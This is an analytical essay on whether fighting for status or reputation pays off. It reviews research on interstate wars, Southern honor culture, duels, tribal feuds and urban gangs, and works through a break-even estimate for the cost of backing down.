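The prediction about targets is the most useful for distinguishing fighting for status from fighting for reputation. Beating a weak opponent is easy, so it shows little about how much a state would endure against a strong one. But Blankenship (2016), in *Article Review 62*, points out that an easy conquest may still assert status.

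Fights for status and fights for reputation stop at different points because both sides can come out of a draw with a reputation for toughness, but only one can outrank the other. The side that loses rank then has its own reason to fight.

### Measuring a status deficit

Renshon's article *Status Deficits and War* (2016) and his book *Fighting for Status* (2017) test whether states start conflicts when they get less recognition than they think they deserve. He measures recognition by the diplomats each state receives. Earlier researchers counted these diplomats, but Renshon weights them by the importance of the country that sent them, using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A country's importance depends in turn on which countries send diplomats to it.

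Renshon also thinks states compare themselves mainly with their peers. He therefore used a second algorithm to sort states into communities with dense diplomatic ties. A state's deficit is the gap between its rank in material power and its rank in status within its community. For example, a state that is second in power but fifth in status has a deficit of three places.

States with larger status deficits were more likely to start both wars and lesser military disputes. A state's deficit within its own community predicted this better than its deficit in the world as a whole. Starting a conflict raised a state's status on average, and winning added only moderately to the gain. Compared with satisfied states, dissatisfied states attacked opponents that were relatively weaker and closer to their own rank, much as the theory predicts.

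Robert Trager, another reviewer, suspects that this last pattern follows from the definition of dissatisfied states. Such states are strong for their status, so their opponents would tend to be weaker and relatively high-ranking even if they chose opponents at random. In a community of eight, six of the seven possible opponents of a state that is second in power and fifth in status are weaker than it is, and four outrank it. Trager also points out that a rising power automatically acquires a status deficit if foreign embassies don't keep up with its growth. Its growth, rather than the missing recognition, might then explain why it fights.

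Some of the rankings are hard to believe. Bavaria ranks first in 1817, although it had recently lost territory at the Congress of Vienna, while England ranks fifth. Prussia ranks only fifth among the German states. Renshon accepts that the method needs work, partly because it puts each state in a single community, whereas Prussia was competing with both its small German neighbors and the great powers.

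More seriously, status deficits had no effect on conflict before the First World War, when leaders supposedly cared most about status. Among major powers, deficits within their communities did not predict which states started disputes. Renshon found some support for his theory when he compared major powers only with one another, but the reviewer Kathleen Powers calls these results unstable. His evidence is therefore strongest for small states after 1918, while the best-known accounts of status competition, such as Germany's rivalry with Britain, concern great powers before 1914.

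Two recent theses try to improve on the measure. Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status*, combines diplomatic ties with material capabilities and membership in institutions. *The Architecture of Recognition* (2026) argues that researchers often confuse a government's beliefs about another state's status with the recognition it gives that state. An embassy is at best evidence of recognition, and a government may open one just because its citizens trade in the host country.

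### Lebow's count of motives

The most quoted evidence that status causes war is Lebow's list of wars since 1648, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010). It includes 94 of the roughly 150 interstate wars in that period. Each of the 94 killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. Lebow used histories, and sometimes original documents, to decide who started each war and whether they wanted security, wealth, standing, revenge or something else.

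Where historians seriously disagreed, he recorded more than one motive. The First World War, for instance, counts under both security and standing, although Lebow himself thinks standing mattered more. This gave him 107 motives for the 94 wars:

| Motive | Times coded | Share of motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Interest (wealth) | 8 | 7% |
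| Other | 7 | 7% |

Standing and revenge account for 73 of the 107 motives that Lebow counts across 94 wars in *Why Nations Fight*. Dafoe cites this as 73 of the 94 wars, but a war can have both motives, so the number of wars may be lower. These motives were also not always the main ones, since Lebow says standing was a "primary or secondary motive" in the 62 wars where he counts it.

Lebow says he tried to make the count hard on his own theory by defining security broadly and favoring other motives over standing whenever he could. But he was still judging the motives of long-dead rulers to test a theory he had already published. He ran no statistical tests because, he argues, his list contains every relevant war rather than a sample. The article also gives inconsistent totals, with 107 initiators in one place and 120 in another, and 29 wars started by rising powers on one page and 16 on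 another.

Lebow has no category for reputation, which is a worse problem for this question. A government that fought to deter later challengers could be counted under either standing or security. He lists the American intervention in Indochina among the wars fought for security, even though McNaughton had put America's reputation first. Lebow also counts only the motives of states that started wars, and security matters more to the states they attacked. His count is still decent evidence that many initiators wanted something besides safety or money.

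### Why humiliated states attack bystanders

The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart has studied what states do after a humiliation, which she defines as the emotional response to a loss of status that seems undeserved. *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022) reports her main statistical finding that states that had suffered a military defeat were 42 percent more likely than those that had not to start a conflict, ranging from a threat to a full war, in the next ten years. Minor powers tended to target the state that had beaten them. Great powers became more likely, after twenty years, to target states that had nothing to do with the defeat.

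Barnhart's *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017) finds a similar pattern among great powers that were forced to give up territory between 1816 and 2000. They rarely took direct revenge. Barnhart argues that they had the most to lose from a second humiliation, so they chose weaker victims to show that they were still great powers. She accepts that revenge and the wish to rebuild a reputation explain some of the aggression after defeats, but argues that they don't explain why a state would attack a weak bystander.

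France's seizure of Tunisia is her clearest example. In 1870 France went to war with Prussia expecting a quick victory. It lost the war and the territory of Alsace-Lorraine, German troops marched through Paris, and the victors proclaimed a German emperor in the palace of Versailles. France was too weak to take revenge. In 1881 it took Tunisia instead. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, encouraged the move because he wanted to draw France's attention away from Alsace-Lorraine.

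As Blankenship recounts, French officials expected little material benefit from Tunisia, and expansion in Africa distracted them from the German threat. The prime minister, Jules Ferry, had been skeptical of colonies until he took office and arguments about France's status changed his mind. The public was so hostile to the venture that his government soon fell.

Reputation for resolve does not explain France's conquest of Tunisia well. Germany could hardly have learned from it how hard France would fight for its own border. The conquest did show that France could project power overseas, as great powers were expected to do.

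Even so, Blankenship doubts that Barnhart can explain why France waited ten years. Barnhart attributes the delay partly to a period of withdrawal after the defeat. Joseph Parent, who reviewed her book, notes that other European empires behaved much as France did in the late nineteenth century, although they had not lost the Franco-Prussian War. An ambitious government blocked by a strong neighbor might also look for easier conquests even if it did not feel humiliated. Humiliation may therefore explain Ferry's change of mind better than it explains the 42 percent.

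### Are wars for status more wasteful?

France and its rivals soon reacted to one another's losses and gains, and Africans who had no part in these quarrels lost their independence. In 1882 Britain occupied Egypt without France, which had long considered itself the leading foreign power there, and France responded by expanding into the Congo. In 1884 Germany took Togo, Cameroon and Angra Pequeña, in what is now Namibia, after Britain had refused to take German colonial requests seriously.

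For states as a group, fighting over rank is more wasteful than fighting for an effective reputation. Such a reputation can prevent later fights, which may make up for some of the losses, whereas one state can rise in rank only if another falls. A ranking might also prevent fights if the losers accept it, just as Maynard Smith's animals avoid fights by leaving a territory to whichever animal reached it first.

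Lebow's record of wars suggests that attacking a weak state for status is often riskier than it looks to the attacker. Initiators won 46 of the wars in his record and lost 45. Nine of the wars drew in most of the great powers, and the initiators lost eight of those. In six of the nine, they had expected a small, isolated war and misjudged who would join in. By Lebow's estimate, the nine wars caused about 90 percent of the casualties in great-power wars. Not all of them were about status, but Austria's attack on Serbia in 1914 shows how a war to put a small neighbor in its place can spread.

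It is also unclear how much status a war brings. Renshon finds that starting one helps, but Barnhart finds that assertive acts after a humiliation often fail to impress other countries, even when they restore pride at home. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because governments have practical reasons to send diplomats to a country that has just become dangerous, and Renshon's measure would count this as a gain in status.

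Recent work is closer to Barnhart's view. In the introduction to *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) argues that war no longer brings status and that the great powers have been among the last to learn this. He finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of 88 uses of force since 1945. In *A calculated risk*, Baird and Grant (2025) argue that a lack of recognition distorts leaders' judgment of risk, particularly when they feel they are already losing, which is one possible reason for these miscalculations. *The Russia–Ukraine War at Four* (2026) counts Russia's great-power status among the war's early "casualties," so if Putin invaded Ukraine partly to restore that status, the war has had the opposite effect.

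### Can others grant status without a fight?

Because a state's status depends on how other states treat it, they can sometimes grant it status. According to Lebow, the great powers treated Italy as one of them after its unification, and China after 1945, although neither was as strong as the rest. They did the same for France after the Second World War. Levy and colleagues report Renshon's finding that states also gained status when they joined international organizations, particularly between 1961 and 2001. Barnhart recommends giving peaceful outlets and leadership roles to states that have suffered setbacks, and avoiding treaties that write their inferiority into law.

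These grants of status are easiest when a new member takes little from the existing ones, and harder when two states both want first place. Granting status may also threaten the giver's reputation for resolve. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded an apology before he would go ahead with a planned summit in Paris. Soviet leaders had resented the flights for years as an affront to their sovereignty. An apology could have looked like yielding to pressure, even though it would have given up no territory. President Eisenhower refused, and relations froze.

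A state can also defend its status peacefully. Wu (2026), in *Status preservation vis-à-vis hegemonic misrecognition*, describes how Canada and Denmark have protected their standing as sovereign states against pressure from the United States, a much stronger ally. They appealed to shared norms, strengthened their international position and accommodated some American demands. Their restraint is not very surprising, because neither could have won a war with the United States.

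Imperial Germany is a more telling case, because it had the means to fight. It had spent years building a fleet to make Britain treat it as a world power. In 1911–12 it gave up the naval race, which it could not win, and relations with Britain improved for a time. Levy calls Germany in this case a great power unwilling to fight for status. Two years later the Kaiser backed Austria against Serbia, and in Lebow's account he thought of the quarrel as a duel in which he was the Austrian emperor's second.

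## Does a reputation for violence protect people in feuds, duels and gangs?

States have no police to call when a neighbor attacks them. Herders on a lawless frontier and teenagers who distrust the police are in much the same position, and they too may fight over small matters to deter later challengers. Their fights are far more common than wars, so researchers can count how often a reputation for violence kept someone safe.

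Unlike farmland, a herd can be stolen overnight. If the nearest sheriff is days away, a herder's best protection is a reputation for pursuing thieves. Thieves judge him partly by how he handles small matters, so he has reason to answer insults as well as thefts. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), use this reasoning to explain cultures of honor, in which even small disputes become contests for reputation. They trace the version in the American South to settlers from the herding borderlands of Britain, who moved to a frontier where the law was also weak. They think the norms outlived the frontier because Southerners came to see answering an insult as part of being a man.

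### Insults in a Michigan hallway

Cohen and Richard Nisbett tested this in three experiments, with 83, 173 and 148 participants. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the South or the North. Each student walked down a narrow hallway, thinking he was there for some other study. For some students, an actor working at a file cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped the student with a shoulder and called him an "asshole." The others made the same walk without the insult.

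| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended a story about a rival's pass at a man's fiancée with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which they gave way to a large man walking straight at them | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

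Southerners who were insulted in front of a witness thought the witness considered them less manly, but they rated their own manliness as high as before. In Barry O'Neill's terms, they worried about their social honor rather than their personal honor.

Southerners behaved just as aggressively when nobody had seen the insult, which also fits the deterrence account badly because they had no audience to impress. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the audience was too weak a test because the witnesses were strangers. But the man in the hallway had nothing to do with the insult either, so the insulter learned nothing when students refused to make way for that man. The students seem to have reacted out of a habit or feeling that might once have deterred thieves.

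Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) argues that psychologists have made too much of these experiments. Southerners did not look significantly angrier than Northerners, the hormone results barely reached significance, and several other measures showed no significant effect. For example, insulted Southerners were no more willing than anyone else to take electric shocks to look tough. According to the critique, only the hallway result has clear statistical support, and there were no known replications. Cohen and colleagues did find that their positive results for the stories and the ratings of manliness differed significantly from their null ones, so the critique is too harsh in saying they never checked this.

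In the closest thing to a replication, IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci (2007, *A Bumpy Train Ride*) had an actor on a Dutch train bump into 21 male passengers and say "Hey, watch it!", while another 21 boarded undisturbed. Observers rated the men's anger on a seven-point scale. Among the insulted men, ratings averaged about 6 for those who cared a lot about honor and 3.5 for those who cared little. This supports a link between honor and anger, but the sample was tiny and the researchers didn't measure whether the angry men acted on their anger.

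Homicide records are better evidence that the pattern matters outside the laboratory. Nisbett compared white male homicide rates in 101 mostly white small towns. After accounting for poverty, murders among acquaintances were three times as common in the South as in the North, according to The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*. Killings during other crimes showed no such difference. *Revisiting the southern culture of violence* (2007) finds that rural counties with more Southern-born whites have more white homicides arising from arguments, even outside the South. Southerners may have taken the habit with them when they moved, though other differences between counties could also explain this.

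These studies do not show that answering insults made Southern men safer, because they did not test whether it reduced thefts or attacks.

### Herding ancestry and armed conflict

Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025), in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, looked for the same pattern in armed conflicts around the world. They estimated how much each ethnic group had depended on herding before industrialization, then matched more than 7,000 language groups in 211 countries to these ancestral groups. For each language group's territory, they counted deadly clashes between 1989 and 2016, leaving out wars between governments. Most were small. The median civil conflict event, meaning a clash that involved soldiers or police, killed two people.

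Within the same country, groups whose ancestors had relied more on herding had more conflict. A one standard deviation increase in herding was associated with an increase in conflict of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the association remained after adjustment for population density, rough terrain, local development and ethnic divisions. In a separate set of African records that describe each event, herding ancestry predicted clashes described as revenge but not other clashes.

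The timing of clashes is more informative about deterrence. Herders' descendants were no more likely than others to have a first clash, but they were more likely to have another soon after. The difference was largest in the next few days and disappeared within weeks.

Cao and colleagues consider this consistent with deterrence, since potential attackers may hold back from groups that take revenge. But those groups have about as many first clashes as their neighbors, and we would expect fewer if revenge deterred attackers well. The study cannot rule out that herders' descendants would be attacked more than their neighbors if they lacked this reputation. Still, it gives much clearer evidence that the norm does harm after the first clash than that it protects anyone beforehand.

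### Duels

The duel of honor was a more orderly way to answer an insult. *The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006) describes it as a mostly aristocratic practice that lasted from about 1500 to 1900. Duels were illegal and often began over something trivial. Both men brought seconds, who tried to arrange an apology and, if that failed, agreed on the weapons and distance. The rules demanded violence from a gentleman who could not get an apology, but they also delayed it and kept friends and relatives out of the fight. Once both men had stood their ground, the quarrel was supposed to end.

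Alexander Hamilton wrote about the risk to his reputation before Aaron Burr, the American vice president, killed him in a duel in 1804. He said he opposed dueling on principle, but he thought his ability to be useful in future public crises would probably depend on "a conformity with public prejudice."

Allen and Reed argue that duels worked as a screen for men with strong ties to the ruling class. Officials of the period often got their posts through patronage, so politicians needed to know who had invested heavily in relationships within that class and would lose a great deal by betraying it. They could not observe this directly, but a man with more to lose would accept a greater risk in a duel to keep his place.

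Suppose that a well-connected gentleman would lose 100 if he were excluded from this class, an opportunist would lose only 20, and each values his life at 1,000. If a duel carries a 5 percent risk of death, the expected loss from fighting is 50, so the gentleman fights and the opportunist declines. At a 1 percent risk both would fight, and at 15 percent neither would, so observers couldn't tell the two apart in either case. A duel therefore had to be dangerous enough to deter opportunists, but not so dangerous that gentlemen also declined. This also explains why duelists often used inaccurate pistols, which tested a man's willingness to take a risk more than his skill. The Irish dueling code of 1777 forbade firing into the air, which would have made the test too easy.

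The risk of dying in a duel varied a lot. James Gilchrist, writing in 1821, counted 172 duels in the reign of George III, in which 69 men died and 96 were wounded. About one in five of the duelists he listed therefore died. The true risk was probably lower, because newspapers were less likely to report duels in which nobody was hurt. The historian Robert Nye estimates that by the end of the nineteenth century, French duels killed at most about 2 percent of participants. At that level of risk, a duel could still satisfy honor but would have screened out few opportunists.

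The screening account explains why only certain people were allowed to duel and why dueling faded as governments began to hire on merit. It explains less well why a man with secure connections would have to prove them again after a chance remark. In any case, a duelist was protecting his place in society, and declining would have been safer for a man who wanted only to stay alive.

### Killers among the Yanomamö and the Waorani

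In a feud, a victim's relatives take revenge for the death on the killer or the killer's relatives, who may then retaliate. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), Chagnon reported on 23 years of research among the Yanomamö of the Amazon forest. About 30 percent of deaths among adult men were violent, and 44 percent of men over about 25 had taken part in a killing.

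Napoleon Chagnon found that these men averaged 1.63 wives and 4.91 children, compared with 0.63 wives and 1.59 children for other men. Much of this gap reflects age, since older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. But among men over 40, the killers still averaged 6.99 children, compared with 4.19 for the others.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, Chagnon's main critic, objected that village headmen were usually killers and might have had more wives because of their position. He also pointed out that Chagnon had counted only living men, which could greatly affect the result. If half of all killers died young with one child each and the other half lived to have seven, killers would average four children, slightly fewer than the peaceful men over 40. But a researcher who counted only survivors would find an average of seven and conclude that killing helps men have more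 children.

In *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman and colleagues (2009) studied the Waorani, who may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. They interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors. *Singing to the Plants* (2009) explains that Beckerman's team designed the study to avoid the objections to Chagnon's work, including the effect of age. Contrary to Chagnon, they found that the more aggressive warriors had less reproductive success than the milder ones.

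Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect how much time passed between raids. When years of peace follow a killing, the killer has time to marry and raise children on the strength of his reputation, but if the victim's relatives strike back soon, he and his family may not live long enough to benefit. Waorani revenge was also unusually thorough. According to Live Science's *Lessons from Earth's Most Murderous People*, it aimed to eliminate the enemy completely, and other Waorani had killed almost half the population. Survivors who expected a fierce man to kill them anyway had little reason to be deterred by his reputation.

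The two studies also made different comparisons. Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who had not, while Beckerman compared more aggressive warriors with less aggressive ones. Both results could be true if a man gains respect from some violence but makes too many enemies with a great deal of it.

The number of wives and children a man has also doesn't show how safe he was. Among one herding people, elders who had taken part in more warfare had more wives and children, apparently because fighting gave them better access to the livestock that a groom pays to the bride's family. Those warriors may have gained from raiding even if nobody was afraid to attack them. The Waorani result is more useful for judging deterrence because it comes from complete life histories. It suggests that fierce men provoked retaliation more readily than they scared off attackers.

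### The code of the street

In *Code of the Street* (1999), the sociologist Elijah Anderson described a similar logic in poor Black neighborhoods of Philadelphia. Residents did not trust the police to protect them, so young people learned to show that they would answer disrespect with force. A boy who let someone take his jacket could expect others to try to take his shoes. Even parents who disapproved of violence told their children to fight back, and many peaceful teenagers acted tough in public.

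Dan Silverman's *Street Crime and Street Culture* (2004) models reputations for violence with a game much like Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game. In Silverman's game, peaceful people imitate the few who gain from violence itself.

Suppose that 10 percent of young men in a neighborhood are truly violent, and that robbers avoid anyone they think is at least 30 percent likely to be truly violent. If only the violent men fought, any man seen fighting would be safe from robbers, so peaceful men would have reason to start fights too. Fighting would protect them until about a third of all young men were doing it, since 10 ÷ 33 is roughly 30 percent. Most of the fighters would then be peaceful men trying to look dangerous. If only 3 percent of young men were truly violent, fighting would spread to just 10 percent.

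Eric Stewart, Christopher Schreck and Ronald Simons tested in 2006 whether the code of the street protects those who adopt it. They used two waves of interviews with 720 African American adolescents from 259 neighborhoods in Iowa and Georgia. Interviewers asked the adolescents how strongly they agreed, for example, that it is important to use force against someone who disrespects you. Those who had adopted the code were more likely to become victims of violence, even after the researchers accounted for how dangerous their neighborhoods were.

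This is better evidence about deterrence than most histories of international crises, because the survey included adolescents who had not been attacked. It does not prove that the code caused the attacks, because young people who adopt it may also spend more time with violent friends. Believing in the code is also different from having a reputation for violence, so a few widely feared people might be safer even if everyone who imitates them is in more danger.

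Anderson's account suggests why the code could backfire. A young man can gain respect on the street by taking it from someone else, so a tough reputation frightens robbers but also attracts rivals who want to raise their own standing.

Social media has made such reputations easier to claim and to test. In *Code of the Tweet* (2020), Forrest Stuart describes gang-associated young people on Chicago's South Side who posted threats and pictures of guns. Rivals searched for evidence that the posts were false, dared the person to prove them, or tried to catch him alone and unprepared. Most of these challenges stayed online, but trying to catch someone alone was more likely to lead to violence. Many of the young people were bluffing, as the ordinary types do in Silverman's model, and rivals knew that many were.

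### Murder between Chicago gangs

Gangs have reputations of their own, which can outlast the members who built them. In *Murder by Structure* (2009), Andrew Papachristos used police records of Chicago homicides to map which gangs killed members of which others. He argues that gangs fight for dominance, and that a gang that doesn't retaliate for a killing loses standing among all the others.

The murders formed lasting patterns of conflict between groups, whatever the killers' personal motives. They also spread through the network, as gangs that had lost a member struck back or attacked someone else. In a 2013 study of Chicago and Boston, Papachristos, David Hureau and Anthony Braga found that gangs tended to return violence and were more likely to attack each other if they had neighboring territories or had fought before.

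The records show that feuds continue after a killing, whereas we would expect fewer murders between the same gangs if killing a rival usually deterred its gang. The records leave out attacks that gangs considered and gave up, so killings may still deter some attacks. But once a gang is in a feud, its reputation seems to endanger its members, because a rival avenging a killing may target any of them.

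A duel could end a quarrel because both men could leave with their honor intact. Gangs have no accepted rule for when a killing has settled the matter. Each side can see its own attack as the answer to the last one, while the other side sees it as a new offense.

### The effect of a working police force

If people fight for reputation because nobody else protects them, they should do it less where the law works. The economist Pauline Grosjean tested this in 2014 using data on where settlers from Scotland and Ulster lived in 1790. Counties that had more of these settlers have higher homicide rates today in the American South but not in the North, and the effect is concentrated where early legal institutions were weak. The settlers arrived with similar traditions, so local institutions probably help to explain why those traditions lasted in the South and faded in the North.

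Having police nearby is not enough to curb violence if residents do not trust them. David Kirk and Andrew Papachristos found in 2011 that Chicago neighborhoods where people saw the law as illegitimate or unresponsive stayed violent through the 1990s, even as poverty fell.

The number of officers matters too. Using data from 242 American cities, Aaron Chalfin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that every 10 to 17 additional officers prevented about one homicide a year. Relative to population, the effect was about twice as large for Black victims as for white ones. The study does not show that people felt less need to look tough, because the presence of patrols can also prevent murders. The larger forces also made more arrests for minor offenses, particularly of Black residents, which could weaken the trust that Kirk and Papachristos found important.

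These comparisons have no counterpart among states, because no country has ever had a police force above it that could arrest an aggressor. The Waorani are a closer parallel to states, because no army or police force made them stop raiding. The anthropologists Clayton and Carole Robarchek report that the Waorani homicide rate fell by more than 90 percent within a few years of peaceful contact with missionaries, which began in 1958. In their account, many Waorani already wanted the raids to end, and Waorani women who had been living outside Waorani territory told hostile groups that the other groups would stop too.

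## Is fighting for reputation a waste or an investment?

No police force protects governments from each other, so a government may hope that fighting today will prevent challenges later. Schelling thought the Korean War was worth fighting for this reason, while Press thinks countries that fight for a reputation waste lives and money. To decide between these views, we need to know how much a fight, or a retreat, changes what other governments do next.

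### The case for investing

In a series of studies, Paul Huth and several colleagues found that governments that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same opponent. These studies mostly covered pairs of long-standing rivals and great powers protecting other states, where reputation should matter most. They also often found that bullying in an earlier crisis did harm, which Schelling's argument would not predict. In a 1997 review quoted in Harvey and Mitton's *Fighting for Credibility* (2016), Huth found only "weak support" for the idea that all of a country's commitments depend strongly on one another.

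Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give the broadest estimate in their 2015 article *Revisiting Reputation*, which covers 2,332 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, then looked at how often other countries started disputes with it. A country that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not backed down for ten years. The comparison accounts for power, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

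They assumed how long the damage lasts rather than measuring it. In their main analysis, a concession counts fully in the following year, then a tenth less each year until it stops counting after a decade. They also tried other rates of decline.

Governments that had no part in the original dispute reacted less strongly. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the opponent who had won the concession, the increase in risk fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. A change of leader made no clear difference. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, an effect that could be due to chance.

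Winning a fight seemed to make later challenges less likely. A country with no military victory in the past decade was 50 percent more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before. But this benefit appears only when the analysis accounts for how many disputes a country has recently been in. Fighting can draw a country into more disputes, so the adjustment may hide some of the harm that fighting does.

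The evidence that backing down carries a penalty is stronger. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the penalty when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, a check on whether countries that yield are weak in ways the data miss. Their measure counts only giving way outright as backing down, not a compromise or a stalemate, so a government might avoid the penalty by compromising instead of going to war.

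### The skeptics' arguments

Press argues that governments judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough interest in doing so. According to Press, German leaders in the 1930s took British and French threats seriously while the Allies were militarily stronger and stopped once Germany gained the advantage, regardless of whether the Allies had kept earlier promises.

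Harvey and Mitton reply that governments learn about one another's interests partly from past behavior. Once Argentina's foreign minister had concluded from Britain's earlier retreats that it cared little about its colonies, he had no need to mention the retreats again. A historian who read only the records of the Falklands crisis would therefore miss their influence. This explains how Press could have overlooked the effect of reputation, but the statistics are better evidence that reputation had an effect.

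Mercer objects on psychological grounds, arguing that people attribute behavior they dislike to an adversary's character and behavior they welcome to circumstances. A rival who wins a concession therefore thinks the other side had no choice and learns little about its resolve. In an essay quoted by Appel, Mercer gives the example of Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake in Korea. Mercer thinks leaders with such worries were often mistaken.

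But the circumstances that led a government to back down can recur. If rivals decide that it yielded because its voters would not accept casualties, they can expect it to yield again whenever its voters feel the same way. Mercer's theory also implies that backing down should not invite challenges, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that it does.

Shiping Tang goes further and calls policymakers' concern a "cult of reputation." He argues that states exist in anarchy, with no authority above them, and so must prepare for the worst. A government cannot safely assume that an adversary who yielded last time will yield again, which prevents a reputation for weakness from forming. However, a government that prepares for the worst can still think some opponents more likely to yield than others. Dafoe and colleagues argue that a reputation can survive in anarchy if its benefits outweigh the sacrifices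 needed to uphold it and if failing to uphold it would damage it. Gangs and herders, for example, form reputations without police.

Christopher Fettweis considers credibility a mistaken obsession that can weaken a powerful country. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he argues that smaller allies gain influence over the United States because they know it will act to protect its reputation. This is a good reason to be wary of allies' warnings about credibility, but it does not show that their confidence is worthless. Force is also not always the best way to reassure them. In *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, Herzog (2025) used surveys in 24 countries to study when American resolve reassured people after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and when restraint did.

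The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) describes scholars as moving toward agreement that reputation matters in some conditions, although they cannot yet fully explain how observers judge it. Even Harvey and Mitton, who defend its importance, call fighting solely for a reputation foolish. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a reputation is worth.

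### The break-even point

To estimate this, we need to know how many extra wars a concession might bring. In *Reputation, History, and War*, Crescenzi, Kathman and Long (2007) studied pairs of states that were close neighbors or included a major power. They recorded 231 outbreaks of war in 84,675 pair-years (one pair observed for one year), or about 0.27 percent a year for each pair. At that rate, a state with twenty such potential opponents could expect a war about once every 18 years.

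Suppose that backing down doubles the risk of war the following year, as it doubles the risk of a challenge, and that the increase shrinks each year by a tenth of its original size. Over a decade, this adds 5.5 years' worth of normal risk (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1), or about 0.3 extra wars. If a typical later war would kill 10,000 of the country's people, backing down would lead to about 3,000 deaths on average. Reputation alone would then justify a fight only if it killed fewer than about 3,000 of the country's people.

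The table applies this to real fights. The smallest is the May 1975 operation to recover the *Mayaguez*, an American cargo ship seized by Cambodia. Gerald Ford ordered it partly to show resolve after the fall of Saigon.

| Fight | American deaths | Deaths per later war needed to break even, if backing down doubles the risk | The same, if backing down raises the risk by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
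| *Mayaguez* operation | 41 | about 140 | about 550 |
| Hypothetical campaign | 3,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Korean War | about 30,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

A small operation can be worthwhile even if the published estimate is much too high. A long war is very hard to justify this way, because it would have to prevent wars more than three times as deadly as itself. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves doubt that many people would now accept losses on the scale of the Korean War to protect American reputation. They think such losses were easier to justify during the Cold War, when the United States was sure to keep confronting the Soviet Union.

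But leaders often cannot predict how large a fight will become. If a small operation has a one in ten chance of growing into a war that kills 30,000 people, that risk alone adds 3,000 expected deaths, which is enough to reach the break-even point.

The calculation leaves out territory or influence that a country would give up in later disputes, which would make fighting more worthwhile, and deaths on the other side, which would make it less so. For Korea, the answer depends above all on which later war is being considered. Schelling was worried about war with the Soviet Union. If a nuclear war would have killed 50 million Americans, the Korean War needed to cut the chance of one by only 0.06 percentage points to break even. No historical study could detect such a small effect, and fighting in Korea might have raised the risk of nuclear war by just as much.

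### When fighting lowers a reputation

The calculation also assumes that fighting protects a reputation, but the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) describes the political scientist Joshua Schwartz's argument that it can do the opposite. After a war with heavy losses, the public and its leaders may oppose the next one, and adversaries who notice this will expect the country to back down. Schwartz bases his argument on survey experiments in the United States and Britain, statistical analysis and historical cases. He expects war weariness to be more likely when a war aims at regime change, involves little direct security interest, brings heavy human and financial losses, or ends in defeat.

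If he is right, long wars are bad investments because they cost more and may leave a country with a worse reputation than it started with.

The American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 shows how the two views differ. Donald Trump had promised to back Iranian protesters and then faced criticism when nothing happened. Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in his first term, thought this was "in the back of his mind" when he attacked, and she expected the attack to strengthen deterrence. But by March, polls showed relatively strong American opposition to the war. On Schwartz's theory, that opposition means the war could leave adversaries less convinced of American resolve.

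A president's view of how much a fight would help the country's reputation may depend on which advisers he asks. *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 250 American national security officials, in which diplomats based their advice on reputation and military officials on the forces available.

Even a fight that passes the break-even test is wasteful if a less harmful step would have worked as well. In August 1981 Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and several observers thought this made him look more resolute abroad. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* finds some evidence that certain domestic choices may affect a country's reputation as much as having fought in an earlier crisis.

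A threat may also be enough. In September 2013 Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons while the United States was threatening airstrikes. Harvey and Mitton call this a clear victory for coercive diplomacy and argue that earlier American action in Iraq helped make the threat believable. The victory was less complete than they thought, because Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

### Why no leader can ignore the expectation alone

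A leader who thinks fighting over minor issues is wasteful may still have good reason to do it. Suppose half of all governments are resolute, and that resolute governments give up minor outposts 10 percent of the time and irresolute ones 60 percent of the time. When a government gives one up, observers should lower their estimate of the chance that it is resolute from 50 to 14 percent. If both kinds of government gave up minor outposts 90 percent of the time, observers would learn nothing from a concession.

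Either pattern can sustain itself. In the first, resolute governments fight for outposts because conceding looks weak, and their fighting makes conceding look weak. Dafoe and colleagues call such patterns "social equilibria" because they depend on shared expectations, which can differ between cultures and periods.

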